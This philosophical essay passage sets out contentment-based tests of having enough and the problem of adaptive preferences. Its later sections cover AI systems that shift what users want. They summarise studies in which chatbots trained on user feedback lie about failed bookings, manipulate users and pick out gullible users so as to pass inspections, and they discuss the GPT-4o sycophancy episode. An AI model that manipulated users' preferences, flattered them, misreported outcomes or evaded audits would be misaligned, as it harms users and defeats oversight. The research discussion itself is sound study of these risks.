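Huseby's rule relies on what most people would accept, while the philosopher Nicole Hassoun relies on the judgement of a reasonable and caring person who tries to see another's life from the inside. In *Sufficiency and the Minimally Good Life* (2021), Hassoun argues that earlier theories had not given a plausible, independent account of the threshold. To find it, she asks whether this person, free from coercion and constraint, would be content to live the other's life. If not, that life falls short of the minimum.

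The judge must care about the other person, since someone who didn't might ignore their suffering. The judge must be free from pressure, since someone under pressure might accept a bad life only because the alternatives were worse. The judge must also be content to live with the drawbacks of the life in question. A landlord deciding how small a decent flat can be might choose a much smaller size for his tenants than he would if he had to live there himself.

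Hassoun's judge has to imagine being the other person, with that person's character, circumstances and history, rather than just having their possessions. Adam Smith described this difference in 1759, using the example of a man whose only son has died. To share the man's grief, I should imagine what I would feel if I were him, with his character as well as his circumstances, rather than what I would feel if I lost a son myself.

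Such a judge would handle two of Hiebert's cases well. The judge would not be content with cotton sheets when imagining life with the patient's skin. The judge would be content with very few possessions when imagining life with the minimalist's values, so the minimalist has enough after all. The widower's case is also straightforward, provided the judge knows what is about to happen to the pension fund.

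The rich man is a harder case. If the judge takes on his whole character, that includes his longing for the yacht, and the judge will be as discontented as he is. If the judge leaves the longing out, someone has already decided which parts of his character count. One answer is that the judge should share another person's feelings only as far as that person's situation warrants them. The rich man's misery seems out of proportion to the loss of a yacht, so a reasonable judge would not feel it. This may well be right, but then only the word "reasonable" excludes expensive tastes, and the procedure gives no way to tell a reasonable feeling from an unreasonable one. The judge would need the same distinction to deal with someone who had been persuaded to love a miserable life.

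An AI system could in principle be the judge, but it would have to meet the same conditions. A machine that needed only a steady supply of electricity might sincerely be content with a life that no human could stand. Its own standards would be irrelevant unless it could also imagine being hungry or lonely.

### Whether this is still a test of contentment

Each of these versions allows that a discontented person has enough, or that a contented person doesn't. A critic might conclude that contentment no longer plays a part in the test, and that "reasonable" is a disguised appeal to an objective floor, a minimum set of goods or abilities that people must have whatever their attitude. Whether this criticism is fair depends on where the reasons for being content come from.

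Whether discontent is reasonable might depend on what the person cares about. A composer may have good reason to be discontented without a piano, while her brother, who has no interest in music, does not. Their needs differ because their concerns differ, so this standard is not an objective floor, though how they happen to feel today doesn't settle whether they have enough. It fits Frankfurt's insistence that people should judge their lives by what matters to them. But it can't easily support the verdict that made reasonable contentment attractive, which was that the rich man has enough. If yachts are really what he cares about most, his discontent is reasonable by his own standards. To say that he has enough, someone else has to judge that a yacht is not worth so much misery.

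Huseby's revised threshold replaces the reasons for contentment with other people's attitudes. It sets the level by what would make most people content, so the standard still depends on contentment. For any one person, though, it works much like an objective floor, because their own attitude cannot raise or lower it.

Hassoun holds that people judge certain lives to be minimally good because those lives are minimally good. The judge's contentment is evidence that a life is good enough, but it doesn't make the life good enough, and the judge can be wrong. Davies similarly reads contentment in Hassoun's account as a rule of thumb rather than the threshold itself.

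This at least avoids a circularity that such tests can easily fall into. Hiebert finds it in the work of the philosopher Roger Crisp, who sets the threshold at the point where an impartial spectator would stop feeling compassion. The spectator may still feel some sympathy for a very rich person with a bad headache, but Crisp calls that "mere benevolence". Compassion in his stricter sense stops once a person can live a sufficiently good life. Hiebert objects that Crisp seems to define a sufficiently good life only as one that calls for no more of this compassion. A contentment test is circular in the same way if it says that people have enough when they could reasonably be content, and then defines reasonable contentment as being content with enough.

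Another option keeps the person's own contentment as the measure but adds a condition on where it comes from. According to Davies, Huseby's requirement that people be content for good reason rules out contentment produced by manipulation. A similar condition could rule out contentment that rests on ignorance, like the widower's. Both conditions could also apply to the revised threshold, making it the level at which most people would be content if they knew the facts and nobody had manipulated them.

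But "good reason" can mean two things. If it means that the person's life really is good enough to be content with, the test again depends on an objective standard. If it means only that the contentment came about in an acceptable way, the test still measures contentment. Someone who knew the facts and was free of manipulation would have enough if they were satisfied, whatever their life contained. This version has the best claim to be called a contentment test, but it needs a rule for which causes of contentment are acceptable. Lies and manipulation are fairly easy to rule out. It is much harder to decide whether contentment counts when people have got used to having very little.

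## Does contentment count when people have adapted to having little?

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox can't reach a bunch of grapes and decides they are sour. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the fable to describe how people come to want less. His essay *Sour Grapes* (1982) is about utilitarianism, but it raises a difficulty for any theory that uses people's own wants to decide what they should get, because a lack of options may already have shaped those wants. In his 1983 book of the same name, Elster remarks that a utilitarian would see no loss of welfare in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox thought them sour anyway. But the fox thought so only because it couldn't have them, so its opinion is a poor reason for giving them to someone else.

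The same difficulty arises for the contentment test. Under Frankfurt's definition, people can lack something they have stopped wanting and still have enough. Under Huseby's version, people who have given up hope but are still unhappy don't count as having enough, but those who have adapted so well that they are satisfied do.

### Sour grapes and deliberate change

The fox in the fable wrongly decides that the grapes are sour. It could have stopped wanting them without believing anything false about them, and some ways of doing that seem sensible. Stoics and Buddhists have long advised people to want what they can have. A keen runner with a weak heart might deliberately take up birdwatching and learn to love it.

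Elster calls this deliberate kind of change character planning. In sour grapes, the change happens because it relieves the frustration of wanting something out of reach, and the person doesn't notice it. Elster reserves the term "adaptive preference" for this unconscious kind, though many later writers use it for both. He also thinks character planning tends to raise people's opinion of what they have, while sour grapes tends to lower their opinion of what they can't have.

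Bovens (1992), in *Sour Grapes and Character Planning*, argues instead that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. Suppose a man who can't afford piano lessons says he has no wish to play. If he still goes to every recital he can, envies his cousin's playing and hopes his daughter will learn, his lack of interest doesn't fit with his other preferences. The runner's new preferences do fit together, because she has come to care about birds and quiet mornings as well as birdwatching.

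Elster also suggests checking whether a person wants something when they are free to have it. If they still don't, sour grapes can't be the explanation. An outsider can sometimes try this, by offering the man free lessons and seeing whether he takes them. The check is less reliable when someone has held a preference for decades. A woman of fifty who turns down a place at school may do so because she has built her life around not having gone, and her refusal doesn't show what she would have wanted forty years earlier.

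However, how a preference formed does not settle whether the person has enough. A teenager who fails every football trial and gradually stops wanting to be a professional has probably gone through a similar change to the fox, and is no worse off for it. Conversely, an innocent woman serving a life sentence might deliberately train herself to be at peace in her cell. That would be wise, and her preferences might be coherent, but nobody would conclude that she had enough freedom.

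### Deprivation without complaint

The Indian economist Amartya Sen applied the objection to whole groups of people. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, describes deprived people who are used to inequality, do not know that society could be different, have lost hope of anything better, or accept the existing order as legitimate. It makes sense for them to take pleasure in small mercies and want only what seems feasible, because this avoids constant disappointment. But a measure of happiness or satisfied desire will then understate how badly off they are. Sen concludes that an underfed and overworked person is deeply deprived whatever such a measure shows.

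Sen's main subject is the position of women within poor families. He reports that an Indian village woman, asked about her personal welfare, might find the question unintelligible or answer by describing how her family was doing. Some scholars had inferred that the idea of personal welfare did not apply in such societies. Sen replies that the women's attitude itself helps to keep an unequal division of food and medical care in place. In his words, acute inequalities often survive "precisely by making allies out of the deprived". He adds that political movements and paid work outside the home can change this attitude sharply.

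Some parts of a person's welfare also don't depend on what the person thinks of them. Sen proposes looking at capabilities, or what people are able to do and be, such as being well nourished, reading and writing, or appearing in public without shame. Deaths are the clearest evidence of deprivation. Women tend to outlive men when both receive similar care, and in the 1980s Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men. Developing countries as a whole had 97. Sen calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's. Asking the surviving women whether they were content would not have revealed this shortfall.

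Sen's best-known evidence that people can fail to report their own deprivation comes from the *General Rural Health Survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949), conducted near Calcutta the year after the great Bengal famine. By Sen's account, 48.5% of widowers said that they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Most of the gap came from the answer "indifferent", which 45.6% of widowers and no widows gave. Yet widows were among the most deprived people in rural Bengal, and Sen saw no reason to think they were healthier than widowers.

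The figures allow several explanations. The widows may have felt well, they may have felt ill and thought that normal for a widow, or they may have known they were ill and thought it improper to tell a stranger. The widowers may also have been older or sicker than most, though that seems very unlikely to account for a nineteenfold difference. Only the first two explanations involve adaptation. If the third is right, the widows were not content, and the survey method was at fault. The survey was also about health, and a person can be in poor health and satisfied with life, or the reverse. So it shows that deprived people's reports can be badly misleading, but it isn't direct evidence that deprivation made anyone content.

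The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a clearer case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She met women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were severely malnourished and lacked a reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they apparently felt no anger about it and did not think it could be different. Afterwards they were much less content, and they demanded clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Judging by contentment alone implies that the programme made them worse off, but it is more natural to say that they had never had enough and now knew it.

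Such cases also affect who gets help first. In *Utility, Priorities, and Quiescent Sufficiency*, Corvino (2019) shows how a rule meant to favour the worse off can do the opposite. He imagines giving €2,000 either to Marco, who is poor, or to Giulio, who is fairly well off and loves showing off new purchases. Giulio would gain 20 units of well-being and Marco 17. Because Marco is worse off, a prioritarian might give his gain a weight of 7 and Giulio's a weight of 5. Marco's gain then counts as 119 and Giulio's as 100, so Marco gets the money.

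But the weights depend on how well each man's life is going, and Corvino points out that the rule gives the wrong result if the poorer person has adapted and is the happier of the two. If the weights in his example were swapped, Giulio's gain would count as 140 and Marco's as 85. The rule would then favour Giulio by a wider margin than a utilitarian would, because Marco had learned to live with less. A sufficientarian who used contentment as the threshold would face the same problem. Corvino would base the weights on income or capabilities instead.

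### How completely people adapt

The objection is more serious if people can get used to almost anything, as many psychologists once thought they could. Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of people's happiness to return towards its earlier level after something good or bad happens. Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell popularised the idea in 1971 with the phrase "the hedonic treadmill". They assumed that people get used to money and prestige much as their senses get used to a bright light or a loud noise.

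Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022), in *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, argue that this comparison is too narrow and that the term "hedonic adaptation" covers a range of processes. They find at least eight explanations in earlier work, including inherited personality, the senses' greater sensitivity to change than to steady conditions, comparison with other people, changed aspirations, new priorities, and norms of modesty or gratitude.

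The differences matter for the contentment test. Take a woman who moves into a flat beside a motorway, hates the noise, and says five years later that it doesn't bother her. The noise may now sound quieter to her. She may hear it as clearly as ever but seldom notice it, or notice it but no longer think quiet matters much. She may have moved her bed to the back of the flat. Or the noise may bother her as much as ever, but she has decided it would be ungrateful to complain about a cheap flat.

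In the last case she has only changed what she says, and isn't content. Klausen and colleagues note that researchers have worried about this kind of relabelling since the early days of adaptation theory. If she moved her bed, her contentment is well founded because her circumstances have improved. The objection from adaptive preferences applies most clearly to someone who has stopped caring about quiet because she couldn't have it. A survey that recorded only her satisfaction each year would not distinguish these cases.

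People may adapt less completely to hardship than the idea of a hedonic treadmill suggests. In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2016), Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi used surveys that followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. People became less satisfied with their lives when they fell into poverty, and they showed little sign of recovering while they remained poor. Richard Lucas found a similar pattern for disability in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007). He studied 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain from several years before they became disabled to several years after. Their satisfaction fell by a moderate to large amount and recovered little.

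These findings make the contentment test look better, because they suggest that discontent often persists for as long as its cause does. But they do not fully answer Sen's objection. The Germans who became poor could remember having more and lived among people who still had more, whereas Sen was writing about people who had always been poor and saw others like them living the same way. Such people cannot show the drop in satisfaction that these studies look for, so we can infer little about them from the lack of adaptation among the newly poor. The same would be true of humans born after AI providers had taken over. The first generation might feel the loss of work and influence for the rest of their lives, while their grandchildren might not feel it.

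People can also adapt to good fortune, which is one reason the amount they need to be content might keep rising. Adaptation can therefore make the contentment test's standard for having enough too high as well as too low.

### When adaptation seems sound

Disability is the most disputed case, because many disabled people say that their lives are good and many non-disabled people find this hard to believe. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger called this "the disability paradox" in a 1999 article of that name. They interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and 54.3% of those whose disabilities were moderate to serious rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Both those who did and those who didn't said that a good life depends on balance between body, mind and spirit, and on harmonious relations with the people around them.

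The study does not show that disability makes no difference to how people feel. Nearly half of the interviewees did not give their lives a high rating, and the study, unlike Lucas's, did not follow people from before they became disabled. A person can be less satisfied than before and still rate life as good, so the two sets of findings are compatible. But given Albrecht and Devlieger's result, anyone who assumes that a serious disability must make life bad has to explain why so many people with serious disabilities disagree.

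The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes rejects the general practice of dismissing disabled people's satisfaction on the grounds that they have adapted and no longer know what they are missing. In *The Minority Body* (2016), she defends the view that a disability need not by itself make a person worse off, though it often does in a society that fails to accommodate it. She argues that people who explain away this satisfaction as adaptation already assume that disability is bad, so they can't use the explanation to show that it is. Explaining satisfaction as adaptation would also let someone dismiss gay people who say they are glad to be gay as having merely adjusted to something they can't change.

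Barnes seems right that the label proves nothing by itself. Her argument doesn't show, or need to show, that every contented person is a good judge. A defender of a caste system could also accuse critics of begging the question when they discount the contentment of people at the bottom. In both cases, deciding whether the contentment counts takes more than the fact that people have adapted.

One candidate is what people did while adapting. Davies says people who become disabled may adapt by thinking critically about their situation and exploring their new abilities and social identity. A man who loses his sight might learn Braille, make blind friends and discover that he enjoys radio drama far more than he ever enjoyed films. His preferences are adaptive in the broad sense, but he formed them by trying things out. Davies adds that something would have gone seriously wrong if people never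 adjusted their preferences to changed circumstances. The women Nussbaum met, by contrast, had not come to accept dirty water by trying clean water and finding they could do without it.

This contrast is not enough on its own, because people born disabled have not compared their lives with another kind either, and Barnes would give their testimony just as much credit. Most people have never been the other sex or grown up in another country, and this hardly disqualifies them from judging their own lives.

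### Four replies

Frankfurt was aware of the problem. He concedes in a note that discouragement may lead people to settle for too little, and says that the absence of complaint doesn't prove that a person's life is fulfilling or that it is reasonable for them to be satisfied with it. But he adds that fitting one's desires to one's circumstances is not in itself evidence that something has gone wrong.

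Both points are sound, and together they cover the contented poor and the contented disabled. They also show that Frankfurt did not regard all satisfaction as reasonable. But he does not say what would count as evidence in either direction. The appraisal he describes in his main text works for the blind man, who has found new things to care about. It works much less well for someone whose poverty has narrowed what matters to them, because they can honestly appraise their life by their own standards and approve of it.

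Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about international development, judges the preference itself instead of using the person's own standards. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she argues that a preference should concern a development worker if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that did not support basic flourishing, and the person would probably give it up after thinking it over and living in better conditions.

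A woman who eats last and least because she believes that women need less food probably meets all three of Khader's conditions. A well-fed monk who chooses to fast does not meet the second, and the blind man does not meet the first, at least if people can flourish without sight. The third condition depends on what the person would come to think, so an outsider who suspects that a preference is bad is making a prediction that may be wrong. The women in Andhra Pradesh confirmed such a prediction when they began to demand clean water. Khader treats people with these preferences as able to think for themselves, and she wants outsiders to work out improvements with them.

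Under the third condition of Khader's definition, a preference does not count as worrying if deprivation has affected someone so deeply that no amount of reflection or comfort would now change their mind. Yet that person may be the one whom deprivation has harmed most. A defender could reply that outsiders should almost never be confident that someone is beyond persuasion. That is a good practical rule, but the definition still excludes anyone who really is beyond persuasion.

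In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), Dale Dorsey argues that adaptive preferences do not, as a category, have less authority than other preferences. Some may deserve less weight, but for reasons that could apply equally to preferences with quite different histories. The woman who eats last, for example, has a false belief about nutrition. An heiress who lives on champagne might have an equally false belief, which would discredit her preference just as much, even though her circumstances never forced her to want less.

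On this view, a contentment test needs a general account of when a person's attitude has authority, but no separate rule about adaptation. People whose contentment meets that account's conditions have enough, however they came to feel that way. The test rightly treats disabled people's satisfaction like everyone else's and does not hold the failed footballer's change of heart against him. But the general account must then resolve the difficult cases. If an attitude has authority whenever it rests on true beliefs and expresses what the person really values, a well-informed woman who sincerely values her own subordination has enough. Dorsey's argument does not commit anyone to that result, but avoiding it requires a further standard, and concerns about adaptation are one way to show the need for it.

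Davies concedes that contentment marks only one important kind of sufficiency. A contented person has a weaker claim, or none, to benefits meant only to make them feel better about their life, but they may still have claims on other grounds, such as a lack of autonomy. The contented women in the village still needed clean water, even though they didn't need anything to cheer them up.

Davies's lower threshold, a tolerable life, also depends on how people experience their lives. A life is intolerable in this sense if its burdens crush a person, for instance by grinding them down emotionally, deadening their enthusiasm, or making them wonder whether living is worth it. Some people carry on through extraordinary suffering, so Davies doesn't treat carrying on as enough to make a life tolerable. Other people can often tell how bad someone's pain is without asking, for instance when the person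 gives up a favourite activity or accepts constant drowsiness from strong painkillers. Understanding pain can also make it easier to bear, as when a patient knows that it will end in thirty seconds. Some people with severe cognitive disabilities can't put their pain in context like this, so they may find milder pain intolerable.

People can adapt to bad conditions until they find them tolerable, just as they can become content with them. Davies accepts this and says that people who have adapted keep their other claims, because the lower threshold identifies only the urgent claims. If two people live in equally bad conditions and only one finds them intolerable, that person is worse off in one respect and has a stronger claim to help.

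This is plausible when the two people really do differ in how much they suffer, but troubling when groups differ in how they have learned to respond. If a single doctor had gone to Singur and treated first those who found their condition hardest to bear, the widowers would probably have come before the widows. The widows would still have had a claim based on their health, and Davies can say that it should have counted too. But Davies admits to having no good answer for cases where the two kinds of claim conflict. Davies also concedes, more broadly, that giving weight to how people feel about their lives tends to preserve existing inequalities, because privileged people are used to living well and oppressed people are not. Davies's pluralism reduces this effect but does not remove it, and Davies defends the view as perhaps the best of several unsatisfying options.

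### Whether anyone can tell without knowing what a good life is

The former mayor cannot bear to see machines make every important decision, but suppose his grandchildren have never known anything else. They are healthy, have close friends and plenty to do, and think of their grandfather's bitterness as nostalgia. They grew up without any say in how their town was run and do not want one, though nobody set out to make them feel this way.

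Applying Elster's distinction to people who say they don't care who makes decisions requires no theory of the good life, because it depends only on how they came to feel that way. They never had an ambition to talk themselves out of, but lack of opportunity may explain why. The best way to find out would be to offer them real influence and see whether they wanted it. If they understood the offer and still declined, powerlessness would no longer explain their indifference well, except through habit. But only those in charge could make the offer. Bovens's question, whether their preferences fit together, doesn't depend on an offer. If they flew into a rage whenever a machine closed a footpath they liked, their claim not to care who made decisions would be less convincing.

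Dorsey's approach also does not require a list of the things that make a life good, though it does require a standard for which attitudes have authority. The grandchildren's upbringing would not matter in itself. If they knew what having a say involved and their indifference reflected what they valued, that indifference would count as much as their grandfather's resentment.

But these methods assess only the attitude itself. They can show that the grandchildren's contentment is informed, coherent and not a reaction to having no choice, but not that a life without political influence is good enough. Someone who thinks it isn't will say that the grandchildren have made an honest mistake. The methods can also lead us to fault harmless attitudes, such as the footballer's.

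Khader and Davies can say more, but only by relying on some view of what people need. For Khader, the verdict depends partly on whether basic flourishing includes a say in public decisions. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes political participation, while a shorter list of food, health, safety and companionship would leave it out. For Davies, the verdict depends on whether the grandchildren have enough autonomy, and on whether people can be autonomous in their own lives while machines govern the town.

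Neither approach requires a complete theory of the good life. People who disagree about religion, work and family can still agree that chronic hunger is bad for a person, which is enough to conclude that the village women lacked something they needed. Both approaches are far less decisive about the grandchildren, because the two sides disagree about whether comfortable people need a share of power.

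## Why might a provider lower people's wants instead of meeting them?

An AI provider whose job is to keep humans content might need fewer resources to change what they want than to supply it. A small model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows when this would happen.

Suppose a person is content whenever their supply of goods, r, reaches their aspiration level, t. Both count only goods beyond what the person needs to stay alive. The provider pays 1 for each unit it supplies and x²/100 to lower the person's aspirations by x. Because x is squared, each further unit of reduction costs more than the last. For example, it is harder to talk someone out of wanting a home of their own than out of wanting a second holiday.

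The person starts with aspirations of t = 100. Meeting them in full takes 100 units, which cost the provider 100. If the provider lowers t by x, it spends (100 − x) on supplies and x²/100 on persuasion. The first few reductions cost almost nothing, and each saves one unit of supply. By the fiftieth, a further reduction costs as much as it saves, so the provider stops there. It spends 50 on supplies and 25 on persuasion, 75 in all, and the person is as content as if they had received everything they first wanted.

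If persuasion becomes ten times cheaper, at x²/1000, even the last unit of aspiration costs less to remove than to meet. The provider's cheapest course is then to lower t to zero, supply nothing and pay 10. Halving the original cost of persuasion would be enough to make the provider do the same, though it would then pay 50.

Great wealth would not remove the incentive to lower wants, because only the relative price of supplies and persuasion matters. If both became ten times cheaper, the provider would still lower aspirations by 50. Time may matter even more, because the provider has to supply goods every year, but a change in what someone wants can last. If one round of persuasion at the original price lasted ten years, lowering t to zero would cost 100, while supplying everything over the same period would cost 1,000.

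The provider in this model has to keep a person content, and it uses as few resources as it can to do so. It has no malice toward anyone. This result depends on counting all contentment equally, however it came about. A provider that also cared about what the person's life contained would have a reason not to lower t, even if persuasion took no resources.

A party that gains from human discontent has an incentive to raise people's wants instead. If a company earns 1 for each extra unit people want, and pays x²/100 to raise their wants by x units, it makes the most profit, 25, by raising them by 50. Advertisers already do something like this. A rival AI system trying to turn humans against their provider could do it too, and the humans would then fail the contentment test even though their provider had taken nothing away.

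### Preferences that a system can change

Before chatbots became widely popular, researchers had studied a version of this problem in recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or posts to show people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, examined the incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. Some tastes are easier to satisfy because there is more material to suit them, or because people who hold them strongly click more. Cultivating such tastes takes time, so the incentive is strongest for a recommender trained to maximise clicks over a long period.

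Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose preferences they could observe directly. The users began with similar tastes, but the researchers designed the simulation so that users with certain other tastes were more predictable, and so easier to keep engaged. Users also tended to shift their preferences towards whatever they expected to be offered, much as the fox did with the grapes, so a recommender could change what they wanted by changing what it showed them.

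The recommender trained for the long term led users away from their original tastes and made them converge on one that was easier to satisfy. It scored 7.49 on the preferences users had at each moment, compared with 5.71 for a recommender that considered only the next choice. On the preferences users started with, it scored −0.08, compared with 1.99. The recommender that served users' original tastes worse would therefore have done better on a test of current satisfaction.

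The researchers then retrained the long-term recommender to also give weight to the preferences users started with and those they would have developed if they had seen a random selection. Its score fell to 5.28 when measured by current preferences but rose to 6.21 when measured by original preferences.

Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from shifting users' tastes, and they noted that nobody had yet measured how much real recommenders shift tastes. The users' tastes also changed without becoming more modest, just as someone steered from gardening videos to political ones wants no less than before.

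Two years later, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, described the difficulty in general terms. Engineers usually represent what a person wants with a reward function, a rule that scores each thing a system might do. They then train the system to earn the highest total score, on the assumption that the rule stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead let the rule depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the system can influence. Write R(θ, a) for the score that a person in state θ gives to action a. One natural goal is to maximise the sum of the scores the person gives at each moment:

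R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …

The system can raise this total by choosing actions that the person already likes, which raises r in the cost model, or by changing θ so that the person gives higher scores, which lowers t. For example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it finds that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She goes back to fast food and is truly satisfied.

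In another example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. At first he hates them and scores the exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, who scores each further exposure at 100. If the system plans three or more steps ahead, the later scores outweigh the first, so its best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change only once. If the changed person would give sufficiently higher scores on average than the unchanged person ever could, changing them is the best policy for any system that plans far enough ahead.

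One remedy is to score everything by what the person wanted at the start. This works in the cost model, because a provider that has to meet a person's original aspirations saves nothing by lowering them. But a system that learns Bob's preferences when he already believes in conspiracies will try to keep him believing, even if he later has doubts. The remedy can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that followed his first ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. The remedy also would not help the mayor's grandchildren much, because they have no aspirations from before the machines took charge.

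Scoring everything by what the person wants at the end is worse, because it ignores any earlier objections. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the standard way of training chatbots resembles this, since people rate a reply after it has affected them. They compared eight possible goals and found that each either left incentives for unwanted influence or made the system too cautious. The most cautious goal lets the system act only if the person would prefer that action to inaction in every state of mind they could reach. Bob would want different things as a believer in conspiracy theories than as a sceptic, so in his case the system can only do nothing. Someone therefore has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable, because this can't be settled mathematically.

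### Training on approval

These arguments concern what an ideal system would do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether real language models would learn such behaviour. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and retrained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In four settings, the users talked about their problems as if to a therapist, tried to book tickets, asked whether to try something harmful such as smoking, or asked about politics.

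The chatbot began to behave badly within a few rounds of training. It encouraged violence and drug use when users wanted encouragement, and agreed with extreme political views. In the booking setting, the ticket-buying software returned an error, and users tended to give the chatbot poor ratings when it told them so. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk people out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

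The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead. Of all the experiments, this one is closest to the cost model, because the chatbot could not supply a ticket and so reduced the demand for one. But it changed a simulated customer's mind about one trip, which is much less than lowering what someone wants from life.

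In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made only some users "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints about their background, whether or not these described them as gullible. It encouraged their harmful habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. A random check of 100 conversations would include only about two of these users, so an AI provider that behaved this way might easily pass an inspection.

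Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were gameable, the retrained chatbot scored no worse on these tests than the original. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data.

Williams and colleagues also had a retrained model write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Still, training can evidently produce manipulation without any expression of hostility.

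The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers admit that some of the ratings were unrealistic. They argue that the problem would arise even if only a small minority of real people rated replies this way, and the 2% result supports them. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and did not produce much more harm than training over one or two. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about slow attempts to change what people want.

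### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with real users on 24 April 2025, when it began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. A sycophantic model tends to flatter people or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

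The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that guided training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Users' approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it, and the automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' favourable response and later called this the wrong decision. Training and testing shared a weakness, because a model that had learned to please people would do well on tests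 of whether people were pleased.

The episode supports the claim that systems trained on approval can learn to win it, but it does not show a system making people content with less. A user's thumbs-up is a judgment of a reply, whereas contentment in Frankfurt's sense is an attitude to what one has. Flattery may even raise aspirations. Someone whose chatbot praises a hopeless business plan might quit a job that had satisfied them.

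User ratings of Anthropic's Claude suggest that the problem is not limited to OpenAI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for ones that could distort a user's picture of reality, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues note that users may really want to defer to the model, but training on these ratings would encourage the behaviour either way.

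### Where sycophancy comes from

Many chatbots learn from human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies, a second model learns to predict which ones people will prefer, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give replies with high predicted scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this increases agreement with false beliefs. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's predicted score and β is how strongly training favours high scores, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

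For example, suppose a user states a false belief and the chatbot initially agrees half the time. If agreeing scores 1 and correcting the user scores 0, training with β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to 73%, and β = 2 raises it to 88%. But if the chatbot initially agreed only 1% of the time, β = 1 would raise the rate to less than 3%. Training can quickly strengthen a tendency the chatbot already has, but it has much less effect on one it rarely shows. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score, just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common.

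Approval may also be less to blame than this analysis suggests. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. The models first learned to imitate example answers, and by the end of that stage their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

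These findings are compatible, because Shapira and colleagues explain how training strengthens a model's existing tendency to agree, and Yang and colleagues find that much of this tendency is present early on. But they make sycophancy weaker evidence of an incentive to please, since a model may agree with people largely because the example answers it learned from did. Similarly, an AI provider might soothe people who complained because it had learned from examples of soothing replies, even if it gained nothing from their contentment.

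### Measurements since 2025

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Its later models were less sycophantic in tests. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists sycophancy scores on one set of test prompts of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 and 4 for two versions of GPT-5. In preliminary tests of GPT-5, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

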